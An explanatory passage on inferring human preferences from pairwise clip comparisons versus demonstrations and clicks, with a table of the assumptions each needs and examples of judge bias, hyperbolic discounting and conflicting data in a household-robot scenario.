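Learning what people want from their comparisons requires fewer assumptions than learning it from recorded behaviour. The learner knows which two options the judge had, and each clip shows what an action led to, so the judge's false beliefs about what actions lead to matter less. Treating a click as a comparison between the items on a page requires more assumptions than using a judge's explicit comparison.

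| Assumption | Demonstration | Comparison of two clips | Click on a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner knows which options the person considered | Needed, and often wrong | Holds if they watched both clips | Fails if they overlooked an item |
| The person can carry out their choice | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The person knows what their choice will lead to | Needed | Needed only for what happens after the clip | Needed, because they haven't seen the item yet |
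| The choice reflects what they want on reflection | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Comparisons still depend on the assumption in the last row. Someone who chooses the better clip under R gives the same answers as someone who chooses the worse clip under −R, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to judges too. In practice, a designer asks people to pick the better clip and makes the mild normative assumption that they try to do so.

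Judges can also be biased or try to teach, as the Atari contractors may have done when they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball. Hyperbolic discounting affects comparisons as well. A person with this bias will pick $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 if asked again on day 30. A noisy-choice model would treat the reversal as random error, even though the same bias produces both answers, and someone has to decide which answer the system should act on.

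Using both kinds of data can at least expose some of these mistakes. If the owner walks around the rug every day but chooses the direct route when comparing clips, a learner that assumes one reward and random errors will infer a moderate penalty for rug steps. That penalty may be wrong under every plausible explanation of the conflict. The robot should instead treat the conflict as a sign that its behavioural model is wrong, and ask the owner why they take the detour.
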